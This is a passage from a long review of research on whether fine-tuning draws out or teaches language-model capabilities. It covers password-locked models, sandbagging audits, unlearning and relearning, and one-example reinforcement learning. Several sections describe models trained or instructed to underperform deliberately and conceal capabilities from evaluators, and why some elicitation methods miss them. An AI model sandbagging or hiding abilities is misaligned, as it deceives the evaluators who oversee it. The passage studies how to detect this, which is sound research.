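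A much shorter program should do the same thing. The researchers made the fine-tuned copy by training SmolLM3 on the maths dataset, which they estimate at about 30 million bits. A program that contained this data and repeated the training would produce the same copy. Not counting the code, it would be more than a thousand times shorter than the program that stores the weights. The claim that pretrained models can need gigabytes of adaptation therefore seems to rest on an upper bound that is far too high.

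Post-training greatly shortened the program needed to adapt a model. It also raised SmolLM3's best scores from 58.4% to 82.8% on maths and from 49.6% to 70.5% on instruction following. For both post-trained models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little further improvement, whereas the pretrained models had needed millions of bits or more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that post-training "collapses" the complexity of reaching a high score.

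This is partly to be expected, because both models' post-training included training data for the same maths and instruction-following tests. The post-trained model has already learned from such data, so a program that adapts it does not have to contain any. The researchers point out this problem. To separate the effect of this data from other effects of post-training, they repeated the comparison on translation and on e-SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. They plot the curves for these tasks but do not discuss them or give numbers, so it is unclear how much of the effect remains.

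Some of the improvement could also have come from midtraining. If the pretrained models were again those from the end of the first stage, the post-trained versions had gone through midtraining as well. For SmolLM3, midtraining used another 3.2 trillion tokens, compared with 37.5 billion unique tokens in post-training.

A short program for a post-trained model also doesn't show that post-training added little, because the program's length doesn't include information that post-training has already put in the weights. Post-training the Olmo3 models used 45 billion tokens, or about 180 gigabytes of text.

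### Replying to the critics

Raghavendra and colleagues argued against the superficial alignment hypothesis because accuracy keeps rising with more fine-tuning examples, and Lambert made a similar argument. Vergara-Browne and colleagues respond by including a target score in the hypothesis, so it can hold at one score and fail at another. For example, Olmo3-32B can be easy to adapt to 72% accuracy but hard to adapt to 90%.

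Vergara-Browne and colleagues also disagree with Chen and colleagues, who counted as superficial only what a change to the output layer could achieve. When Vergara-Browne's team trained only the output layer of Olmo3-7B, the resulting programs were long and did poorly on maths. Their length is not surprising, because an output layer has so many weights that storing Llama-2-7B's at 16 bits per weight would take 2.1 billion bits. Vergara-Browne's team see no reason to call knowledge superficial only if a linear change can bring it out. That is a fair objection to Chen and colleagues' definition, though not to their measurements.

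Other work compresses the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version. BitDelta reduces this difference to about 1 bit per weight with little loss in performance, and takes this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little information. For SmolLM3, 1 bit per weight would still be about 3 billion bits. The maths dataset takes only 30 million bits, and the difference cannot contain more information than the data and code that produced it, so 1 bit per weight greatly overestimates the information that fine-tuning adds.

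### Does this settle what "superficial" means?

The new definition sets no maximum program length or minimum score for an adaptation to count as superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues write that there does not seem to be a principled way to choose these thresholds, so they report the whole curve relating program length to score.

This resolves part of the dispute, because LIMA's supporters and critics are describing the same curve. Supporters can point to the large gain from a few thousand bits, and critics to the slow progress afterwards. But without thresholds, it is hard to see what result would refute the hypothesis, since its supporters could answer almost any failure by accepting a longer program or a lower score. The definition is more useful for comparisons, such as whether one model needs a shorter program than another to reach the same score on the same task.

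The hypothesis also requires the task to be complex without the model, but nobody knows how to measure this complexity, C(T_δ). The researchers could not estimate it for any of their tasks, so they could not calculate how much information a model contained about them. The requirement is useful in principle. For example, a short program can make a model recite an invented phone number, but this does not support the hypothesis, because a short program can also print the number without a model.

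A more serious problem is that program length ignores computing time. Finzi and colleagues discuss AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play at board games by training only on games against itself. A program containing the rules and the training method would be short, because both are simple to describe, but it would be odd to say that AlphaZero learned almost nothing.

The same could happen with a language model. Suppose a model understands English but cannot do arithmetic. A short program could generate millions of practice problems, calculate the answers and train the model on them. The task would be simple with the model but complex without it, because it requires understanding English. By the definition, this would support the superficial alignment hypothesis, even though the model learned all its arithmetic while the program was running.

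Short programs are therefore good evidence of elicitation only if they also do little training. A short prompt meets this condition best because it leaves the weights unchanged, and a program that fine-tunes on a few examples comes close. But a short program that trains the model for weeks could teach it a great deal.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using task complexity to judge whether releasing a model's weights would make a dangerous task easier. The program's length matters because anyone could copy and share a 500-byte program once it existed. But length does not measure how hard the program would be to find or how much computing power running it would take.

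### Program length and excess description length

EDL starts from nearly the same calculation as the programs that contain training data, but it counts only the answers, whereas a program must also include the questions it trains on. Random labels add almost nothing to EDL, while a program that stores them can be very long. Donoway and colleagues can calculate EDL exactly for a particular training run, but the result depends on the training method. Because task complexity is the minimum over all possible programs, it does not depend on any one method, but nobody can calculate it. The evidence that EDL tracks prior knowledge is also stronger than the evidence that task complexity does. It includes the controlled experiments in *Bits That Count*, while the comparison of pretrained and random networks changes everything that pretraining provides at once.

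## Capabilities hidden behind a password

Researchers usually have to infer whether a base model had an ability before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning fails, they can't tell whether the model lacked the ability or the fine-tuning was inadequate. To avoid this problem, they can take a model that does a task well and train it to do the task badly unless the prompt contains a password. They use the password to check that the model has the capability. Then they leave the password out, try an elicitation method and measure how much of the gap between performance with and without the password it closes.

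### How the models were made

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt makes it answer well across the task. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the capability itself. For translating French words, a request to act as a professional translator would count, but a prompt containing a French–English dictionary would not. A capability can therefore be present but hidden from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that works.

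Each capability was locked by fine-tuning a model on a mixture of good and bad answers. Prompts with the password, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", were paired with good answers, and prompts without it were paired with answers from a weaker model. The locked coding model, for example, had 7 billion parameters but learned to write like the much smaller Pythia-1B when the password was missing.

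They did this for four main tasks: 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 competition maths problems, 3,726 pieces of faulty code to criticize, and 15,439 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They used separate problems for locking, elicitation and testing, so a model could not pass the test by memorizing answers.

### From one demonstration to a few hundred

On the three tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. Training repeated the same few examples many times. One solved problem can't teach a model to program, so the fine-tuning must have elicited an ability the model already had.

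Eliciting the hidden capability on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a single letter is less informative than a full response and easier to memorize. The Bayesian picture of prompting illustrates the first effect. If the model gets 60% of questions right in its strong mode and 30% in its weak mode, each correct letter only doubles the odds of the strong mode, whereas a single page of working code might be enough to identify it. But ten correct letters would still multiply the odds by about a thousand, so the need for hundreds suggests that memorization matters too.

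How much of the hidden capability fine-tuning recovered depended on the quality of the demonstrations. On maths and coding, training on GPT-4's answers brought the locked models close to their score with the password. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models usually did better than Llama but often stayed far below their score with the password, however many examples they saw. On code critique, models trained on reference critiques also fell short of that score. Training on critiques written by the strong model itself closed the gap, so the shortfall came from the reference critiques rather than the model.

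In a control experiment, fine-tuning on a few of the weak model's *bad* answers also raised accuracy slightly in two of the four tasks, though much less than good demonstrations did. Those answers contain nothing worth imitating, so further training of almost any kind may weaken the password lock slightly.

Unlocking one capability usually unlocked others. Demonstrations from one branch of maths restored performance on the other branches, and a model locked on both maths and coding regained both after training on only one. This mostly held even when each subject had its own password, although transfer between MMLU subjects was uneven. In another variant, the model was trained to solve problems well in English and badly in Spanish with formulas in plain text. A few demonstrations were enough for it to produce correct solutions in the Spanish format, although it had seen none during locking.

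### When there are only rewards

Someone who can't write good demonstrations may still be able to recognize a good answer. Greenblatt and colleagues tried several kinds of reinforcement learning for this case. In each round of expert iteration, the locked model answered 640 problems and the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers. Fifty rounds required 32,000 graded answers, while training on demonstrations required one to four examples.

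Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance in coding and critiques, provided that the locked model's weak answers were good enough. It worked much less well in maths, where a model imitating Pythia-1B almost never reached a correct solution, and it failed when the model was locked to produce random tokens. These models had the capability by construction, but they produced no successes for the reward to reinforce, as with the film quotation that some Qwen models never produced. A little fine-tuning on mediocre demonstrations often helped by supplying the first few successes.

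### Why the lock comes off so easily

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) suggest a possible explanation in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They trained small models on artificial tasks such as counting how often the letter *a* occurs in a string. They then fine-tuned the models to count *b* instead, using strings in which *b* often occurred exactly once more than *a*. On those strings, a model could get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one.

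Jain and colleagues fine-tuned models that could count *a* to count *b* instead. When pretraining had rarely involved counting *b*, fine-tuning seems to have left the old skill intact and added only a thin change on top, which they call a "wrapper". After fine-tuning with a low learning rate, the models were bad at counting *a*, but deleting only 5 to 15 neurons restored that skill and damaged the new one. A simple classifier could also still predict the number of *a*'s from the models' internal activity.

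They also retrained the models on the original task. The models recovered the ability to count *a* within 100 to 1,000 steps if pretraining had included many examples of counting *b*, and in about 3,000 steps if it had included few. A comparison model that had first learned to count only *b* needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate to learn to count *a*. Fine-tuning at higher learning rates could also change the computation behind the original capability.

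A second experiment used models that write children's stories. The researchers fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The most useful comparison is between models that started this retraining with the same low rate of twists:

| Model | Start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned twists, then lost them (first learning rate) | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
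| Learned twists, then lost them (second learning rate) | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never saw twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The models that had once been able to write twists relearned faster, and the third model caught up only at the end. Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories, so the difference at 30 steps may be only two to four stories. The training loss is better evidence, because it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the comparison models never reached.

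Password-locked models might be easy to unlock only because fine-tuning locked them, since fine-tuning may just add a wrapper around existing capabilities. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on small models that apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. They locked some models after training and trained others with the password from the start. The latter needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, though still not many. This is reassuring, but the models had only 18 million parameters and performed a toy task.

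### Comparing the methods

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared a wider range of methods. They included prompting, prefilling (writing the first words of the model's answer for it), activation steering (altering the numbers inside the network as it runs) and fine-tuning. It used password-locked models and "circuit-broken" ones, which had extra training that disrupts their internal processing when the password is missing. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, summarize its verdict: prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden capabilities but steering could not, and on coding only fine-tuning worked. (Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test.)

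Later teams have rerun these methods, with rather different results. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, took both kinds of model from *The Elicitation Game*, in versions built on the base and instruction-tuned models from Mistral. These are the accuracies they measured without the password:

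| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Random noise added to the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
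| Training selected attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

The tests were multiple-choice, and several of these results are no better than the score of about 25% expected from guessing. On the password-locked models, prefilling and solved examples clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning, although the earlier work would suggest the opposite. Niyigaba and colleagues developed the last method. It compares the model's internal activity when told to answer honestly with its activity when told to underperform, then trains only the attention heads whose connections to related heads weaken most.

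Le and colleagues got nearly the opposite result for fine-tuning. They locked eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on grade-school science questions and measured the share of the gap that each method recovered:

| Method | Lowest and highest average across the eleven models |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 90–103% |
| Setting an internal value to its level with the password | 94–101% |
| Setting the same value to zero | 6–101% |
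| Random noise added to the weights | 0–3% |

The number and type of demonstrations may explain some of the conflict. Niyigaba and colleagues drew their demonstrations from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and some of their other comparisons used as few as four or 16. Greenblatt and colleagues had already found that multiple-choice questions need hundreds of demonstrations. Results also varied a lot between fine-tuning runs. When all weights were trained, the standard deviation on the locked base model was 17 points, so a single run could have been misleading.

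The second method in Le and colleagues' table is a form of steering. They average the network's activity with and without the password and take the direction v that separates the two averages. They then change the activity h at a few layers to

h′ = h − (h · v)v + tv

where v has length one and t is the usual position along v when the password is present. In one model the position was about −28 without the password and +68 with it. Accuracy stayed low until the value had moved about 61% of the way, to around +31, and then rose sharply. Setting it to zero covers only 29% of the distance, which explains why that often failed. Le and colleagues think the steering in *The Elicitation Game* failed for a similar reason, because it pushed the activity in a direction without making sure that it went far enough. A tester who stopped halfway would have seen almost no improvement and might have concluded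 that there was nothing to find.

Steering in this way needs no correct answers or changes to the weights, and two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the direction. But the examples have to show the model behaving honestly, and for the locked models they came from prompts with the password. Without the password, Le and colleagues recovered only about 28% of the gap on questions about hazardous knowledge. The comparison with fine-tuning is therefore not quite fair, since fine-tuning never used the password.

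For circuit-broken models, the measured recovery can depend heavily on the scoring method. Le and colleagues tested steering on one such model released with *The Elicitation Game*. Steering seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and they put the genuine recovery at 35%. On a circuit-broken model they built themselves, no method, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19%, although the capability was still present: with the password, the model scored within four percentage points of the original.

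The best method also depends on the model. Niyigaba and colleagues instructed ordinary models to underperform on MMLU, then tried to restore their scores. Five solved examples raised Qwen3-32B from 27% to 73% but lowered Mistral-24B from 24% to 16%. Fine-tuning all the weights brought Qwen to 64% and Mistral to 68%, so a test using only solved examples would have badly underestimated Mistral.

### Gains in models with nothing to hide

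A real evaluator doesn't know which models are hiding capabilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind test of this situation, which the UK AI Security Institute ran with researchers at FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of them password-locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and another team tried to identify which of the five were hiding capabilities.

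Prompting was a poor way to tell which models were locked. The testers tried sixteen system prompts as well as solved examples, and some prompts unrelated to the task, such as Bible verses, improved the ordinary models as much as the locked ones. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration worked far better, raising one locked model, Cedar, above the score it reached with its password. The other locked model, Oak, gained about 35 percentage points on a set of hacking exercises, but the testers ran out of time and the researchers found this only afterwards.

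With the password, however, Oak gained only 13 points. Much of its improvement must therefore have come from something other than undoing the lock. Ordinary models improved too. One gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions after a single demonstration, and most learned to win nearly every game of tic-tac-toe. The tic-tac-toe result is a clear case of teaching with one example because, as Taylor and colleagues point out, the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen.

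The testers also chose the point in training with the highest evaluation score. This is a sensible way to find the most a model can do, but it inflates the apparent gain, particularly when scores are noisy.

Transfer between tasks was less dependable than in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and one science demonstration raised its score by 17 points on the hacking exercises and 41 points on tic-tac-toe. Oak underperformed only on the hacking exercises, and demonstrations of other tasks barely raised its score on them. To rule out a particular capability, an evaluator should therefore train on the task that requires it and not rely on a related one.

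### From locked models to natural ones

A naturally latent capability may be harder to elicit than a password-locked one. Greenblatt and colleagues had recently trained the locked model on good answers to the same task they later tested, and it could produce such answers whenever it saw the password. They warn that this may make the good answers unusually easy to elicit. A base model might have all the parts of a skill but no prompt that makes it combine them. Their weak models had also learned to attempt the task properly, so reinforcement learning had more successful answers to reinforce than it might in other settings.

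On the other hand, nobody has trained a base model to answer badly, so there may be less to undo when eliciting something like instruction following. The number of demonstrations needed to unlock a password-locked model therefore isn't a reliable upper or lower limit for behaviours that nobody deliberately hid.

Failed attempts are even harder to interpret, because details of the set-up can still matter after fine-tuning. Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to play chess, presenting the game so far either as one line of standard notation or as alternating chat messages. The models trained on chat messages still made more illegal moves after training, even though both layouts contained the same moves. Training mostly removed the effect of how the instructions were worded, but not the effect of the layout. A closely related model that continues text instead of chatting made illegal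 moves well under 1% of the time, and none of the fine-tuned versions matched it. More training might have closed the gap, but an evaluator who tried only the chat layout would have underestimated the model's chess ability.

Evaluators can at least use password-locked models to measure how often a method misses a capability that is present. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some capability. The evaluator's method detects the capability 90% of the time when it is present and never reports it when it is absent. If the method finds nothing, the chance that the model has the capability falls to 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. But the 90% figure would come from artificial locks, and if the method detects only half of naturally latent capabilities, the chance after the same result is 33%.

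## Knowledge that was suppressed and knowledge that was never learned

Suppose two models fail the same biology test. One learned biology in pretraining, and its developers then trained it not to use that knowledge. The other never saw any text about biology. Retraining should distinguish them, as with the two models that failed the test on 2 + 2, because only the second has to learn the subject.

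Password-locked models have knowledge that was suppressed. The comparison also requires a model that definitely lacks the knowledge, and the most reliable way to get one is to control what goes into pretraining.

### How quickly suppressed knowledge returns

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge or skills from a model and leave the rest intact. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether unlearning removes the knowledge and skills or only hides them. They pretrained a small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another of the same design on English alone. In a parallel experiment, they taught one model all four arithmetic operations and another only addition and subtraction.

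They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. This is about the best that unlearning could achieve by changing a model's outputs. They also trained a network with random starting weights to imitate the English-only model on the same kinds of text.

Finally, they trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, which is less than 1% of the Korean in the bilingual model's pretraining. They tried ten learning rates and compared the best results. The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same speed. Multiplication and division showed the same pattern. The two imitators had learned to give the same outputs, so the difference must come from their starting weights. This is strong evidence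 that a model can keep a capability that hardly shows in its outputs.

Practical unlearning methods had the same weakness. One cut a model's accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1%, while its accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 88% to 80%. Fine-tuning quickly restored the skill. When Lee and colleagues trained a randomly initialized network to imitate the suppressed model, the skill returned much more slowly with fine-tuning, in some cases almost as slowly as in a model that had never learned it.

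They also tried a halfway version, mixing the suppressed model's weights with random noise and then repairing its other abilities by imitation. The more of the original weights they overwrote, the more slowly the suppressed skill returned, as expected if those weights still held the skill. Small fine-tunes can also weaken a model's trained refusals.

### Relearning compared with learning from scratch

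Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured both kinds of retraining on the same scale. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and used several methods to keep or take biology out of them. They then counted how much biology text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an ordinary model did:

| Why the model lacked biology | Biology text needed |
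|---|---|
| It learned biology, then went through unlearning | 13 million tokens |
| Its pretraining left out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Its pretraining also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science | 92 million tokens |
| It learned biology mostly in separate parameters, which the researchers then set to zero | 92 million tokens |

The unlearned model needed about a seventh as much text as the model with the strictest filter. Most of that difference presumably came from biology knowledge that unlearning had left in the weights. The model in the last row had trained on biology articles but still relearned as slowly as one that had not. Relearning speed therefore seems to depend on what remains in the weights, not on what the model was once trained on.

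Thirteen million tokens is far more than the single demonstration that unlocked some password-locked models. But the target was also much harder, since the model had to predict text from all of biology as well as it had before. A few examples might have been enough to restore much of its performance on a short test.

Filtering also worked on larger models. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered data. These models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of later training on the removed subject, whereas several hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards. These figures are not directly comparable with those for the Wikipedia models because the texts and the standard for recovery differed.

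### Why fast relearning does not prove storage

A model can quickly learn a fact it had not already stored if it has learned related facts. Suppose neither of two models was trained on a certain chemist's year of birth. If the first assigns equal probability to 100 years, learning the right one takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. The second has learned when the chemist studied, which narrows the choice to ten equally likely years, so it needs only about 3.3 bits.

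In the Wikipedia experiment, related knowledge made only a modest difference. The model already trained on medicine and chemistry needed 85 million tokens of biology, about 8% fewer than the 92 million needed by the model without that training. The reduction could be much larger for a narrow topic closely related to something the model has already learned well.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that relearning time has no reliable baseline. If a fact returns after 50 steps of retraining, we can't tell from that number alone whether the fact was still in the weights or was learned again. They therefore retrain a model on some of the facts targeted for unlearning and test it on others that can't be inferred from them. For example, learning the year of one historical event doesn't reveal the year of another.

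Researchers applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, retrained it on 628 multiple-choice questions and tested it on 157 others. For facts from pretraining, the model recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same training. The retraining did not include the tested facts and so cannot have taught them, which makes the result better evidence of elicitation than any relearning speed.

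The 88% slightly overstates the remaining knowledge because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70% on questions with four options, 88% of that would be about 62%, which is still most (81%) of the original model's advantage over guessing.

Deeb and Roger also checked that their method does not give a model knowledge it lacked. They invented names and birthdays and trained a model that had never seen them on four fifths of the set. It scored at most 31.2% on the rest, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. In another test, they arranged the training so that the birthdays had to remain in the model's earlier layers, then trained its later layers to hide them. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining on other hidden birthdays brought it back to 83%.

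A failure to recover facts is harder to interpret. An unlearning method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, and retraining on some would then not uncover the others. When the researchers taught the model the invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning, two of the three methods left recovery below 35%, little better than guessing. They suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are easier to remove than facts from pretraining. Their approach also doesn't suit skills such as coding, because practising one part of a skill helps with the others.

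*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that suppressed knowledge came back mainly when the retraining text had a similar sentence structure, and that a shared topic mattered less. LoRA also recovered the knowledge faster than retraining all the weights. The number of relearning steps therefore depends on several choices unrelated to what the model knows.

Slow relearning can also mislead. *UNO* (2025) compared image generators after unlearning with control models that were never trained on the unlearned images. The unlearned models relearned handwritten digits more slowly than the controls but relearned celebrity faces faster. Unlearning can hardly leave a model with less knowledge of the digits than one that was never trained on them, so it must also have made the model harder to retrain.

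### Fine-tuning on known and new facts

The experiments so far compare models with different histories. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, instead compared facts within a single model, the base version of Google's PaLM 2-S. For each question, they used ten different prompts, each with four solved examples, and collected the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples per prompt. They sorted the facts into four groups:

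- Highly known (24%): the most probable answer was right with every prompt.
- Maybe known (23%): it was right with some prompts.
- Weakly known (17%): it was never right, but at least one random sample was.
- Unknown (36%): none of the 170 answers was right.

They then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions, varying the share of unknown facts. Accuracy on separate questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data. By then the model had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. It had learned all the unknown ones after 50 passes. Part of this difference in speed follows from the definitions, since the model could already answer many of the known questions. But the model also has to learn unknown facts one by one, like the concepts in the toy model of teaching.

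The new facts also came at a cost. The table shows accuracy on test questions when all the training examples came from one group, first at the best stopping point and then after 50 passes:

| Training facts | All test questions | Highly known test facts |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% → 35.4% | 95.0% → 73.5% |
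| Unknown | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% |

After learning only unknown facts, the model got wrong over 40% of the facts it had known best. When the training data mixed known and unknown facts, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown examples the model had learned. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were not in the training data. For example, learning where places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies.

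Training on maybe-known facts gave the best results overall. It raised accuracy on other maybe-known facts to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on highly known facts. Gekhman and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model to use its knowledge better, not just to adopt a style or format.

Training on some unknown facts raised accuracy on others to only 3.2%, whereas retraining on some suppressed facts brought back most of the others. The two experiments used different models and question formats, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. If the model had already stored most of the unknown facts in a form that was easy to elicit, training on some of them should have brought out more of the others.

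### Later tests of the damage from new facts

Later researchers confirmed the damage on other models but disputed the explanation. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on an equal mixture of known and unknown facts. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the training data contained no unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

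The 2024 study had suggested that learning unknown facts teaches a model to give answers its knowledge doesn't support. To test this, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had names blended from real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. The model learned both kinds perfectly. With a million new facts, the blended names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, but the codes lowered it by no more than 4. If the model had picked up a general habit of making things up, or had run short of storage space, both kinds should have done similar damage. The better explanation is that new facts interfere with existing facts about similar names.

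The damage is avoidable. Penalizing the model for moving away from the outputs of an earlier copy of itself reduced the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts almost as well.

Another of their experiments comes close to separating elicitation from teaching. When they trained only the attention layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model learned to answer in the right format and kept 93% accuracy on known facts outside the training set, but it learned just 1% of the new facts. Training only the feed-forward layers taught it 94% of the new facts but did the usual damage to its accuracy on known ones. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that adapters in feed-forward layers can memorize more per parameter. The experiment also suggests that if training only the attention layers is enough to produce a behaviour, the training probably didn't need to add many facts, which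 gives a practical test.

When real facts are sorted into known and unknown, the unknown ones tend to be more obscure, which might make them harder to learn for other reasons. To avoid this problem, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people and chose which ones a model would learn about before fine-tuning. When every training example of one type of fact was new, such as which university each person had attended, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. The concentration of new facts within a type mattered more than their share of the whole dataset. Adding a small number of known facts late in training restored much of the lost accuracy, which would be surprising if the model had lost the old facts entirely.

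### Facts a model has stored but cannot recall

A model may contain an answer that it never produces in many attempts. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models, and trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether an answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 samples. This shows that the model had some information about the fact. It doesn't show that the model could easily have learned to say the answer, because recognizing an answer is easier than recalling it.

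In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could recall facts they had stored, without needing access to the models' internal activity. They gave models the part of a Wikipedia article that comes just before a fact, checked whether they could supply the fact, and then asked about it without the article. A fact counted as recalled only if the model could answer differently worded questions about it in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models could supply 95–98% of the 2,150 facts in context, but failed to recall 25–33% when they had to answer immediately. Letting models reason first recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. These models probably store a smaller share of facts from sources other than Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in pretraining.

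Reasoning can help even with questions that need no calculation. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that models sometimes reach an answer by first writing down related facts, much as a solved example in a prompt can make the right continuation more likely. If a model invents one of those facts, its final answer is more likely to be wrong.

Training can improve this kind of recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that, by default, models reason about factual questions less well than they could, and that RLVR can improve this reasoning. To the extent that such training helps a model recall facts it had already stored, the gain is elicitation, even if the model would have appeared not to know those facts when tested on immediate answers.

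## Mathematical reasoning from one example or thirteen parameters

Researchers have used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) mostly on mathematics, because a program can check the final answer. One team trained a model on a single problem, and another trained only 13 parameters. Both got large improvements. So little training could hardly teach mathematics, so it seems to have elicited something already in the models, but what it elicited is unclear because other researchers got similar improvements from rewards unrelated to the right answer. It could be mathematical skill, memory of the test problems, or just the habit of finishing an answer in the expected format.

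### One problem and two million attempts

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model specialized in mathematics, on one geometry problem. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score.

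The experiment reduced the information in the training questions and answers, but not the amount of computation. Each step used 128 copies of the problem with eight attempts at each, and the best model came after 2,000 steps, or about two million attempts.

A problem about wind pressure on a sail worked almost as well. It requires finding the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, though the dataset lists the answer as 12.8. In 128 attempts before training, the model answered 12.7 57.8% of the time and 12.8 6.3% of the time. It could already solve the problem, and it produced the rewarded answer, 12.8, often enough for RLVR to reinforce it.

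Wang and colleagues chose promising problems by first training on all 1,209 problems and looking for those on which accuracy varied most. The choice mattered fairly little, since 12 of the 14 problems they tried singly raised the MATH-500 score by 28 to 38 points. The exceptions were a problem with a wrong answer in the dataset (18 points) and one that was too hard (9 points). The model almost never earned a reward on either.

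Within 100 training steps, the model was solving the sail problem nearly every time, but its average test score rose another 3.4 points over the next 1,400 steps. By step 1,860, its solutions to the sail problem mixed correct reasoning with multilingual gibberish, though its answers to test problems still read normally.

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on other models. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, with the sail problem as the single example:

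| Model | Before | One problem | 1,209 problems | Share of the gain from one problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6% | 35.0% | 35.9% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.8% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0% | 15.0% | 22.0% | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 44.3% | 49.1% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6% | 37.1% | 38.2% | 58% |

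Training on one problem gave more than half of the full gain in every case, but for Llama the full gain was only 2.3 points. The two Qwen-Math base models did best on both measures.

### How much of the gain was format

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B often failed because it got stuck repeating text and never reached an answer. About 40% of its responses to MATH-500 ended in repetition, and only 60% contained a final answer in the box that the test expects. When Wang and colleagues used a larger model to look for the right answer anywhere in the response, the score stayed at 36%, so missing boxes alone did not explain the failures.

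Several interventions that provided little or no information about mathematics fixed much of this:

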